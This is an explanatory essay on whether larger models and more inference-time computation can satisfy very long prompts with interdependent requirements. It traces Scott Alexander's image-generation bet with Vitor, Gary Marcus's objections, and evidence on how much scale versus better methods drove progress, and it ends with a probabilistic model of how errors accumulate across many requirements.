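# Can larger models and more computation per answer handle very long prompts whose parts depend on each other?

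## The argument and the ten-thousand-word prompt

People disagree about what it means when an AI system follows a short instruction correctly but fails on a longer one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI and human understanding differ in degree, not in kind, so a failure on a hard instruction mostly reflects the current state of the technology. His critics answer that a person can follow an instruction of any complexity, while every AI model fails at some length. The dispute began in 2022 over AI's failed attempts to produce pictures of stained-glass windows, and it now includes a hypothetical instruction ten thousand words long.

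### Models, prompts and computation

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text. Training feeds it the text as tokens (words and parts of words) and adjusts it to predict each next token better. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this leaves open what a trained model computes when it adds two numbers: evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about neither. An image model turns a written description into a picture. Many image models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until a picture emerges. Others, reportedly including OpenAI's GPT-4o, build the picture out of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence.

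A prompt is the text a user gives a model. It contains requirements, each of which is one thing somebody can check in the answer. "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball" is a twelve-word prompt with about six requirements: the style, the farmer, the cathedral, the ball, the ball's color, and the farmer holding the ball. These requirements hardly interfere with each other. In an interdependent prompt, the right way to meet one requirement depends on how the artist meets the others. For example, if a fox has to carry a ball under one arm and read a newspaper, the position of the ball limits how the fox can hold the paper.

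A developer can use more computation by making a model larger or by raising its inference budget. Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Alexander gave round figures of 1 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 100 billion for its successor, GPT-3. The inference budget is the computation used to produce one answer. It can go toward reasoning steps (intermediate text that the model writes and can reread before it answers), repeated attempts, checks, or calls to further copies of the model. Model size is fixed after training, but the inference budget can change from one question to the next. The scale-only account is the view that more of the same resources, with no new kind of mechanism, is enough to explain and extend what models can do.

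The early dispute was about compositionality, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, describes as understanding or constructing wholes in terms of their parts. Alexander described it as "combining different pieces accurately" in a post read out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). His example was a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. The image model DALL-E 2 produced spheres, cubes and the colors red and yellow, and it put the sphere on top of the cube more often than chance would, but it mixed up which color and position went with which object.

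### The bet of June 2022

Soon after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, Alexander tried to use it to design a twelve-part stained-glass window on the virtues of rationality, and he described the results on Astral Codex Ten. The astronomer Tycho Brahe came out well, but when Alexander added Brahe's pet moose to the prompt, the style drifted away from stained glass. When he replaced the moose with a reindeer, the picture showed Brahe in a red and white cap and the reindeer flying. A prompt for a woman in a library, with a raven holding a key in its mouth, produced a library with a window in it and no key in any raven's mouth. Alexander concluded that every object in a DALL-E 2 picture influences everything else in the scene. He still guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the trouble, and he expected the problems to go away "with a few months of future research".

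A commenter who goes by Vitor thought this was naive. He argued that a system could not get such scenes right without an internal model of the world. He thought the language models of the time had the same defect, since they did well only when a request was vague enough to leave room for interpretation. Truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete" to him, meaning as hard as solving artificial intelligence as a whole, and he offered to bet on it.

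Alexander explained why he accepted the bet in a post on Astral Codex Ten, *My Bet*. Marcus had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-3 then answered many of them, and Marcus found new failures in GPT-3 that a later version mostly fixed. From this pattern, Alexander expected image models to improve in the same way. He acknowledged that this proved little, since a programmer could fix a particular mistake in ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, and a critic could still justifiably say that the repaired program had nothing like human intelligence.

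Alexander described the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 8 July 2025. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, including the one about the farmer with the basketball. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander, and Vitor conceded.

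### Deeper patterns and the fox

Alexander took the result as support for a more general thesis, that the "mere pattern-matching" critics often attributed to AI is not a different thing from the "real understanding" they said it lacked. He wrote that a system moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that we call it understanding when its patterns are as deep as the ones people can match. He allowed one exception, a kind of mental agency at which people are still much better, but called this too "a (large) difference in degree rather than in kind". A difference in kind here means one that no increase in the resources under discussion would remove.

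The reasoning behind the thesis goes back to Alexander's 2022 reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten. Marcus held that GPT's ridiculous mistakes showed it lacked something specific, a model of the world. Alexander suggested that people build their world-models out of simpler material. On his account, the brain starts by predicting arbitrary patterns and adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, and some of the layers eventually cohere into something that looks like logic. He gave two biological arguments. When one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work, which suggests that no region owes its function entirely to a special structure. And the roughly five million years that separate people from chimpanzees seemed to him long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain somewhat but too short for it to produce a fundamentally new architecture.

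Both arguments are about brains, and they support Alexander's case only if artificial networks resemble brains in the relevant way. At most they make it plausible that reasoning needs no dedicated organ. They don't show that any particular design of AI model will become able to reason as it gets larger. Alexander added that he was not at all sure his picture was true.

The 2025 post also contains the best objection to its own thesis. Alexander gave GPT-4o a harder, 46-word prompt for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under his arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and on the fox's shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o did not get it quite right. According to a reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the shoulder the raven sat on did not properly join the fox's body. Another reader blamed the layout, because from that angle either the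 fox's head would hide the raven or the raven would hide the fox's head. If so, the prompt was interdependent in the sense defined above, and the model drew the shoulder badly because of a conflict between requirements that it could have met one at a time.

This prompt was not very hard for image models. One reader reported that Flux, an image model from August 2024, drew it perfectly on the first try. Another asked ChatGPT to rewrite the prompt in more detail before drawing it and posted the picture, which another commenter admired. These reports are weak evidence, because a single success can be luck and a third reader found that Flux failed nearly all of the bet's easier prompts.

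But the problem Alexander raised doesn't depend on the fox. Somebody can always write a longer prompt than a model can manage, "but a smart human can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt." He asked whether AI might become good enough for every reasonable task and still never be "infinitely good in the same way humans are". When Marcus attacked the post as a straw man, Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* by pointing back to this passage.

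### The working-memory analogy

Alexander tentatively answered by comparing GPT-4o to someone who hears a prompt once and then has to draw it from working memory, the small store in which a person keeps things in mind while using them. Nobody can do that for a long prompt. He based the comparison on arithmetic, where he thought AIs often fail at the same point as people, who can multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones.

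He said that he could not prove this, and he acknowledged the obvious problem that the model has the whole prompt available throughout, and a scratchpad as well. The analogy fails if taken literally, because a person who heard the prompt once has lost the words and the model hasn't. But it still applies to how much a system can work out in one go. Someone who can look at 347 × 682 for as long as they like, but can't write anything down, will still probably get it wrong because they have nowhere to put the intermediate results. A model that has to settle the fox, the ball, the newspaper and the raven all at once may be in a similar position.

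Readers raised two objections. The first was that models fail at three-digit multiplication because such problems are rarer in their training text, which would make the similarity to human mental arithmetic a coincidence. The second, which is harder to answer, was that models can fail at a simple request because the result is unusual. Image models of mid-2025 kept drawing clocks with the hands at about ten past ten, whatever time the user asked for. A clock showing half past six puts almost no load on memory, but the models were strongly biased toward the usual picture. The same bias may explain why basketballs kept coming out orange. So the analogy can at best explain failures that come from having many entangled requirements, and a long prompt will normally also produce some failures that come from this bias.

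Alexander expected the memory-like failures to end once a model could plan its work, for example by finishing one area of the scene and rereading the instructions before it went on to the next. This forecast is more about computation per answer than model size, and it has held up fairly well. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, it was the company's first image model to include the reasoning machinery of its language models: it plans the composition and reasons about where things should go before drawing, and a mode for paying customers also verifies the output.

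*Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes how language models can also make pictures by writing code, which lets the user or the model revise one part and leave the rest alone. Willison had Google's Gemini 4 Neon make a poster this way. He had to point out where the lettering overflowed its box, because the software he was using did not show the model the picture, so the model could not check it.

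### Where the ten thousand words come from

The 10,000-word figure comes from a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, not from Alexander. The stored copy of the discussion does not include the commenter's name. The commenter doubted the claim about smart humans and would be surprised if a person got every word of a 10,000-word prompt right, even if they could look back at it as often as they wanted.

The reader who made the comment specified that the parts of the prompt must depend on each other. A prompt that lists a square next to a rectangle next to a circle, and so on for pages, would be tedious but manageable. In an interdependent prompt, a person who reads that a raven and a parrot must both sit on the fox's shoulder has to plan ahead for it. The reader expected a mistake somewhere in that process. If 10,000 words were too few to produce one, the prompt could be extended to 100,000.

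This is a guess about people, with no experiment behind it, but it changes the comparison. Alexander's difficulty relied on comparing a real model with an ideal person who had unlimited patience and care, and the reader wanted the model compared with a real person.

A different reader defended the critics' position and bet $100 on it. This reader argued that any given model will fail at some number of requirements, and that in 2028 the best image generator will still be unable to satisfy an arbitrary number of them. The reader would call off the test at a million requirements. A believer in scale could accept this argument, because every model could have a limit even if the limit rose tenfold each year. To show that models differ in kind from people, the critic would also have to show that people have no limit, which the reader with the 10,000-word prompt denied.

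The terms of the proposed bet also ruled out systems with several layers of models, in which a model was assigned to check each requirement and a generator tried again until all the checks passed. Such an arrangement is a scaffold, meaning ordinary program code that surrounds a model, storing material, dividing the work, calling the model again and checking results. The reader thought that people succeed at complex tasks because many small "personalities" inside them compete and cooperate, so the exclusion removes from the machine what the reader credits to the human. The bet may still be a fair test of what one model can do alone, but it is a lopsided comparison with a person, who works with sketches and an eraser and goes back over the list.

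Vitor's concession, in the same comments, settled less of the original disagreement than the bet's result suggests. He admitted that he had been too pessimistic about progress and said he does not believe in "stochastic parrot" theories, on which a model only recombines words by their statistics. But he still considered compositionality one of the main struggles of current AI. Text models, he wrote, find it very hard to follow many instructions at once, especially when the instructions conflict and each applies to a small part of the text. He had recently asked Anthropic's model Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude identified the right places and explained every change, but returned a script that was about half the original length and did not run. It had broken an unstated requirement to keep everything else. Vitor suspected that developers could train such a failure away, but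 that the same kind of problem would then appear elsewhere.

### How much Alexander left to scale

Alexander has separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that human and machine understanding do not differ in kind. He has held this view steadily and defends it again in his February 2026 essay on next-token prediction. The second is the scale-only account, in which he never had high confidence. In his 2022 reply to Marcus, he wrote that he was "honestly close to 50-50" on whether scaling up undifferentiated networks would lead all the way to models of the world.

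He also attached numbers to a set of forecasts. He gave 97% to a language model appearing before 2030 that Marcus himself would call significantly better, and 66% to one that makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. Three more forecasts concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and each added a condition to the one before:

| Forecast about the first widely accepted AGI | Probability |
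|---|---|
| It descends in some important way from the deep learning that produced GPT-3 | 90% |
| The same, and without a paradigm shift built around adding the symbolic systems that Marcus favors | 66% |
| The same, and without any further paradigm shift at all | 40% |

By subtraction, he put 26% on AGI that grows out of deep learning with a new paradigm other than Marcus's, and 24% on AGI that grows out of deep learning but needs something like Marcus's addition. He gave pure scaling less than half. Even pure scaling allowed for larger attention windows, which let a model take in more text at once. He counted these as a bare minimum, not a paradigm shift.

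The 2025 post doesn't rely on scaling alone either. He wrote that the planning and self-reference he expected to solve the fox prompt "might be added in by hand", might emerge from scaling and training, or might come from both. He went further in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. His list there of the landmark discoveries behind today's language models ends in 2024 with reasoning steps and the extra computation per answer that goes with them. He argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning resources into results efficiently, and he thinks the next one may come soon. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that the typical wait for another advance equals the time since the last one. His figures fit a chance of t/(t + n) that the next advance arrives within t years when the last came n years ago. Nine years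 after the transformer, the design behind current language models, the chance of another advance within three years is therefore 25%.

Alexander (2026) still worries about memory. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his reasons for the later dates is that AI could reach a limit on continuous learning and memory that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for". This is close to the problem he first saw with the fox, but here he no longer assumes that planning and rechecking will be enough.

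### The argument in four premises

Nobody in the exchange wrote the argument out step by step. The version below combines Alexander's thesis with the reader's doubt about people, and it goes further than Alexander did. He wrote that a smart human can complete a prompt of any complexity, which contradicts the third premise, and he does not attribute the successes in the first premise to scale alone.

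1. Past failures yielded to scale. Critics said that certain tasks required real understanding, and later models did those tasks with more of the same resources.
2. Long prompts are more of the same difficulty. A prompt of ten thousand interdependent words asks for what the twelve-word prompt asked for, only in a larger amount.
3. People have limits too. A person with the prompt in hand and time to plan would also make mistakes at some length.
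4. So no difference in kind needs explaining. People and models both break somewhere, and what separates them is how far along they break.

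## What the solved failures show about scale

The best-documented support for the first premise is the bet itself, because Alexander and Vitor fixed the prompts in 2022 and one image model after another then had to draw the same scenes. There were five:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a factory, where a man is looking at a cat in a top hat
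- a piece of digital art in which a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- the pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with his red basketball

For Alexander to win, three of them had to come out right at least once in ten tries.

### The bet's record

| Date | Model | Scored by | Score | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
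| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0/5 | none |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3/5 | cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1/5 | cat |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0/5 | none |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2/5 | cat, farmer |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 | cat, llama, farmer |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5/5 | all |

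The two scores for Google's Imagen are for the same pictures. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory based on the pictures of the cat, the llama and the farmer. Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so robots replaced them, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. After readers protested, Edwin Chen showed the pictures to ten raters at Surge AI, his company, which employs people to judge AI output. Nine approved the best cat. They split five to five on the llama, partly because the object at its rear looked like a globe, and none of them saw a farmer. Chen also had people guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail. Alexander withdrew the claim.

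He had read Imagen's score as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress are enough for compositionality gains". The raters' preferences show much less progress than that score did. Twenty of them compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's, without knowing which model had made which, and preferred Imagen on three scenes and DALL-E 2 on two. Google had also announced Imagen before the bet began, so it was a rival of DALL-E 2 rather than a scaled-up successor.

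By January 2024 the models had improved, but unevenly across scenes. Surge AI passed nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures, two of its ten farmer pictures and none of the other thirty. In one near miss, a person who described the astronaut picture without having seen the prompt mistook the fox's lipstick for a cherry. At the end of 2024, Imagen 3's score again depended on the judge. Alexander credited it with three scenes, because the raven picture wasn't stained glass and he could see no lipstick on the fox. Another observer that month accepted the fox and counted four scenes, after looking at only four pictures per scene.

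Allowing ten tries makes a pass easier, since a model that draws a scene correctly 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one correct picture in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). GPT-4o did much better than the rules required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model that got each scene right one time in five would do that about once in 3,000 attempts. So GPT-4o was dependable on these scenes, unlike any earlier model in the table.

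When Vitor conceded, he complained that Alexander had shifted the terms slightly to suit the models, and had claimed victory, retracted it and claimed it again without consulting him. Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behavior and apologized, but the complaint doesn't affect the final score.

### The pattern Alexander was betting on

Alexander took the bet because of what he had seen in language models, whose mistakes he expected size to fix. For his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, he gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine unfinished texts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly when Marcus tried them. When one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 had given the total as five, and the newer model gave three. GPT-2 had completed a text about someone from Mykonos by saying they spoke fluent Creole, and the newer model's completion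 said Greek. But the newer model still failed to track the location of some keys left in a pub, and its completion of another text left a third of a liter of water in a bottle from which all the water had run out.

He counted five to seven successes out of nine, depending on how strictly he judged them. He gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on a second list of prompts, all of which the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar example of his own for each prompt, to check that OpenAI had not added fixes for Marcus's sentences by hand. From these results, he predicted that DALL-E 3 would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and would solve the drawing problems within a year or two.

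The sample is small, and its selection favors the newer model. Marcus picked these prompts because a model had failed on them, and since a language model's output is partly random, rerunning the same model would probably have turned a few failures into successes. Some answers were right only after Alexander reworded the prompt. He argued, plausibly, that Marcus's openings didn't look like reasoning problems and that the model was continuing them the way people really write. Still, those correct answers depended partly on a person who knew what was wrong with the question.

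The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes. Alexander called the newer GPT-3 "bigger" but gave no parameter count, and a developer can improve a model by training it differently without making it larger.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus accepts that Alexander won, and that GPT-4o is markedly better than DALL-E 2, but he denies that success on five scenes shows mastery of composition. He first objects that the test may be contaminated, because once a prompt is public, it can end up in the training data, and a company can have contractors produce many variations on it. He also argues that one good picture is little evidence of how a system made it, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. He credits this point to the cognitive psychologist John R. Anderson, who made it about human minds in the 1970s.

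Marcus also reported new failures. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, in order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Three more tries had similar errors, and GPT-4o misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the mistakes. Marcus said he found half a dozen clear counterexamples in less than an hour. He predicted that such failures would remain easy to find through the end of 2027 because large language models have built-in limits.

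In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander pointed back to the fox and also answered the charge of contamination. He called it trivial to show that GPT-4o succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and cited an example in the comments. Marcus had supplied another example, in which GPT-4o correctly drew him a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee and a red basketball resting on the frisbee.

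The frisbee picture makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had memorized the bet's scenes. It does less to address the broader worry, because the scene follows the bet's template of a person in an unlikely place with a colored object, and contractors could produce training pictures for a whole template. Marcus inferred that the system does well on prompts people have discussed and worse on prompts they haven't, but his new prompts were also stranger, which could also explain the worse results. The bet's scenes mostly put ordinary things in odd combinations, while a five-legged dog is unlike practically every dog in the training pictures. The frisbee scene was new but had ordinary parts, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. This is very thin evidence, but it suggests that how strange a prompt is matters more than whether people have discussed it.

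### Four-eared rabbits and missing pedals

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often works with Marcus, has tested image generators on strange objects, one at a time. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he gave ChatGPT-4o 17 prompts that he had last run in November 2024 and one new prompt. The model had three chances at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after every incorrect picture.

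In November 2024, the model failed 11 of the 17 prompts on all three tries. In July 2025, it failed only four of those, plus the new prompt, and most of its wrong pictures were much closer to what was asked than before. It drew a rabbit with four ears, a violin without a bridge and a bicycle with green wheels, each on the first attempt.

The failures that remained all involved the parts of an object or how it works. An airplane with eagle's wings also had its ordinary wings. When Davis asked for a bicycle without wheels, the model first included a wheel, and then he could not get it to draw the chain properly. He concluded that it had not learned that a bicycle chain forms a loop. A coffee cup full of holes would have leaked. When Davis asked for a bicycle with orange pedals, one pedal was hidden in all three tries. He then asked only for a bicycle with both pedals visible. The first try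 had pedals that nobody could have used, the second had only one pedal, and the third also failed.

Most of these failures involved how parts fit together. On a bicycle, the position of one pedal fixes the position of the other, and the viewing angle determines whether both are visible. A request for a bicycle is therefore a very short prompt with interdependent parts, although its wording looks simple. The improvement since November 2024 was largest for requests that changed one feature and left everything else alone.

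An earlier study, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024), tested how well DALL-E 3 depicts relations between objects. It used 35 prompts, such as "a teacup near a potato", built from seven physical relations and a few household objects. Online participants judged which of 18 pictures matched each prompt. On average, 45% of them saw a match, against 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. The researchers suspected that the gain came from the statistics of the training data rather than a better grasp of relations. As an indirect check, they looked up how often the halves of each prompt ("a potato under", "under a spoon") occur in Google's collection of scanned books. Participants saw more matches for prompts made of more common phrases, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

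This fits the bet's record, in which DALL-E 3 drew nine good cats in top hats but never put a bell on a llama's tail. It falls short of proof, because a correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation unexplained and only two of the 35 full prompts occurred in the books. DALL-E 3 was therefore drawing many scenes that few people had ever described.

### Image models in 2026

Marcus's best-known example from 2022 was a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of what one would expect. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made from an extended version of that example. In it, a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model got the order right, but it also added, unprompted, prehensile toes on the astronaut, a police car, a falling slice of pizza and a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". This is one picture that somebody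 liked enough to post, so it shows that the model can get the order right, but not how often it does.

Lettering is a clearer case. DALL-E 2 could not spell. A mid-2026 update to *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, a note on Gwern's website, says that several generators now produce large amounts of accurate text and that people have mostly forgotten the problem. The latest OpenAI model dates from November. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says the model is 50% faster than before and better at keeping characters and details consistent when editing a picture. It also says that people now make four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools.

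The five scenes of the bet are no longer a serious test. It would take a minute to check whether a current model can put a five-legged dog on a stage between its four companions, but nobody seems to have published results for the image models of late 2026 on Marcus's or Davis's prompts, or on a benchmark of long image prompts. Marcus's prediction also has a year left before it can be settled.

### What else changed between the image models

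*Scaling Image Generation Will Work* traces DALL-E 2's muddled scenes to CLIP, the component that turned a prompt into a blueprint for the part of the system that drew the picture. CLIP compressed every prompt, however detailed, into a list of numbers of fixed length. It had learned by matching images to short captions, and it seldom saw two images with the same objects in different arrangements, so its training did little to teach it the difference between a red box on a blue box and a blue box on a red one. When OpenAI tried a prompt with two colored cubes on GLIDE, an image model that didn't use CLIP's blueprint, GLIDE mixed up the colors less than DALL-E 2 did.

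CLIP's basic version was also tiny, at 0.06 billion parameters. The note recommends replacing it with a proper language model, more than a thousand times larger, and describes this as a known technique that needs no new architecture. But the replacement would also be a different type of model, trained differently on different data, so if the pictures improved, nobody could tell whether the larger parameter count was the reason.

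The real successors raise the same difficulty, because no two models in the bet's record differ only in size. Alexander expected DALL-E 3 to differ from DALL-E 2 only in size, but Conwell and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to more detailed and accurate training captions, many of them synthetic. They also report that GPT-4 rewrites the user's prompt before DALL-E 3 generates an image. GPT-4o reportedly builds images from tokens, whereas DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 use diffusion.

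### Size and method in language models

Better evidence exists for language models, but it requires a common measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, constructed one by fitting a single equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The equation doesn't include model size, computation or date. On this scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend is steady, but we can't infer its cause from that, because almost any mixture of bigger models and better methods could produce a straight line.

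The mixture became easier to see at the end of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that the loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of an index that grew out of Ho and colleagues' method.

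| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only losses from the same company can be compared. OpenAI's first three models predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The o-series models also write reasoning steps before they answer, so part of the gain comes from using more computation per answer. The similar losses show that the gain didn't come from better text prediction, which is the main benefit of enlarging a model in pretraining, though they don't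 prove that the models are the same size.

GPT-4.5 is a better predictor than GPT-4o, with a clearly lower loss, and it scored ten points higher, but it still scored twelve points below o3. The proportions are nearly the same on Ho and colleagues' scale, where GPT-4.5 is 0.32 units above GPT-4o and o3 is 0.74 units above GPT-4o. In this comparison, stronger pretraining therefore helped less than half as much as the training and reasoning that turned a GPT-4o-level predictor into o3. The timing of progress across the industry is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

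Kaplan concludes, according to 机器之心, that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer, and some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he says the total used in one training run is no longer a good guide to what the model can do.

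How fast the methods improve is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. An older estimate, covering 2012 to 2023, is that this amount fell about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that this result depends on a few models, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation. If the commenter is right, the estimate should be lower. The example also shows that scale can substitute for good methods, though it takes much more computation.

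The gains from size and method don't simply add up, either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes innovations that bring little or no benefit in small training runs and a growing benefit in large ones. The transformer seems to be one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes experiments that compare it with the LSTM, an older design. In a run of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the transformer was worth a sixfold increase in computation. At 10¹⁷ it was worth a 28-fold increase, and by extrapolation about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. It makes little sense to divide that 91-fold gain between design and size, since neither would have produced it alone.

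### "No new paradigm" and "size alone"

The first of the two claims in premise 1 is that the old failures went away without a new paradigm. The bet supports this fairly well for image models. Critics had said that the scenes in the bet would require an internal model of the world or something beyond deep learning, but GPT-4o drew them without the symbolic machinery that Marcus recommends. It also drew them without reasoning steps, which OpenAI's image models gained only in 2026. For language models, the claim depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander himself lists reasoning steps among the landmark discoveries, and by that standard the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 did involve a new paradigm.

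The other claim, that size alone solved these failures, has no support in the record of the image models, and the loss figures for language models count against it. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that past failures were solved by more computation together with better data, training and design, all within deep learning. That is still a good reason to expect any particular failure to disappear. But it is a poor basis for predicting that a larger copy of today's model would handle the ten-thousand-word prompt, because it doesn't show which of these the longer prompt would need more of.

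The recorded progress is also all on short prompts. The bet's prompts have 12 to 22 words, Marcus's stage scene has 35, and Alexander's fox prompt has 46. Between 2022 and 2026, image models got much better at strange content in prompts of roughly the same length. They could have done so without getting any better at prompts two hundred times as long.

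## Length, number of requirements and interdependence

A prompt can grow in length, in number of requirements, and in how much those requirements depend on each other, and these usually increase together. Under the second premise, the ten-thousand-word prompt is just a larger amount of what the twelve-word prompt contained, which overlooks these differences. A paragraph about the history of the cathedral adds text without changing the picture of the farmer. A list of fifty more objects for the shelves behind him adds requirements. A sentence saying that every object must cast a shadow on its neighbor adds a single requirement that makes the placement of each object depend on the others. If models fail on long prompts, it matters which kind of growth causes the failure, because more resources might fix one and not another.

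### The requirement graph

Interdependence is easier to discuss with a mathematical graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point is a requirement, and a line joins two requirements when the way an artist meets one changes which ways of meeting the other still work.

If only the order matters in the reader's long row of squares, rectangles and circles, the graph has one line between each shape and the next. A thousand shapes have 999 lines, and someone can draw the whole row while looking back only at the last shape drawn. Now suppose the opening sentence describes the fox with his newspaper, and a sentence 9,000 words later puts a raven and a parrot on his shoulder. This adds only a few lines to the graph, but they connect the end of the prompt to the beginning. An artist who started drawing after reading the first page may already have put the newspaper where the parrot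 has to go.

The number of possible lines between requirements grows much faster than the number of requirements. A prompt with n requirements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. The farmer prompt has five requirements if the ball and its color count as one, so it has 10 pairs. If the ten-thousand-word prompt has one requirement for every ten words, which is sparser than the farmer prompt, it has 1,000 requirements and 499,500 pairs. That is 200 times as many requirements as the farmer prompt, but almost 50,000 times as many pairs.

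Most of those pairs would have no line between them, since most objects in a big scene never come near each other. But some constraints involve more than two objects. A fox with two paws can hold any two of a ball, a newspaper and an umbrella, but he can't hold all three, and no single line in the graph shows that.

### What small errors add up to

Suppose a model meets each requirement with the same probability p, and its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one requirement doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. The chance of meeting all n requirements is then pⁿ.

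| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 5 met | All 1,000 met | Number of requirements at which half the answers are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 90% | 6,931 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on each requirement gains less than one percentage point on a test that scores requirements separately. On the thousand-requirement prompt, its share of perfect answers rises from almost zero to more than a third. Someone who saw only whether the finished pictures were right could easily conclude that the model had gained a new ability. A new ability could also cause a sudden jump, but checking for one would require scoring the requirements one by one to see whether that rate had jumped as well.

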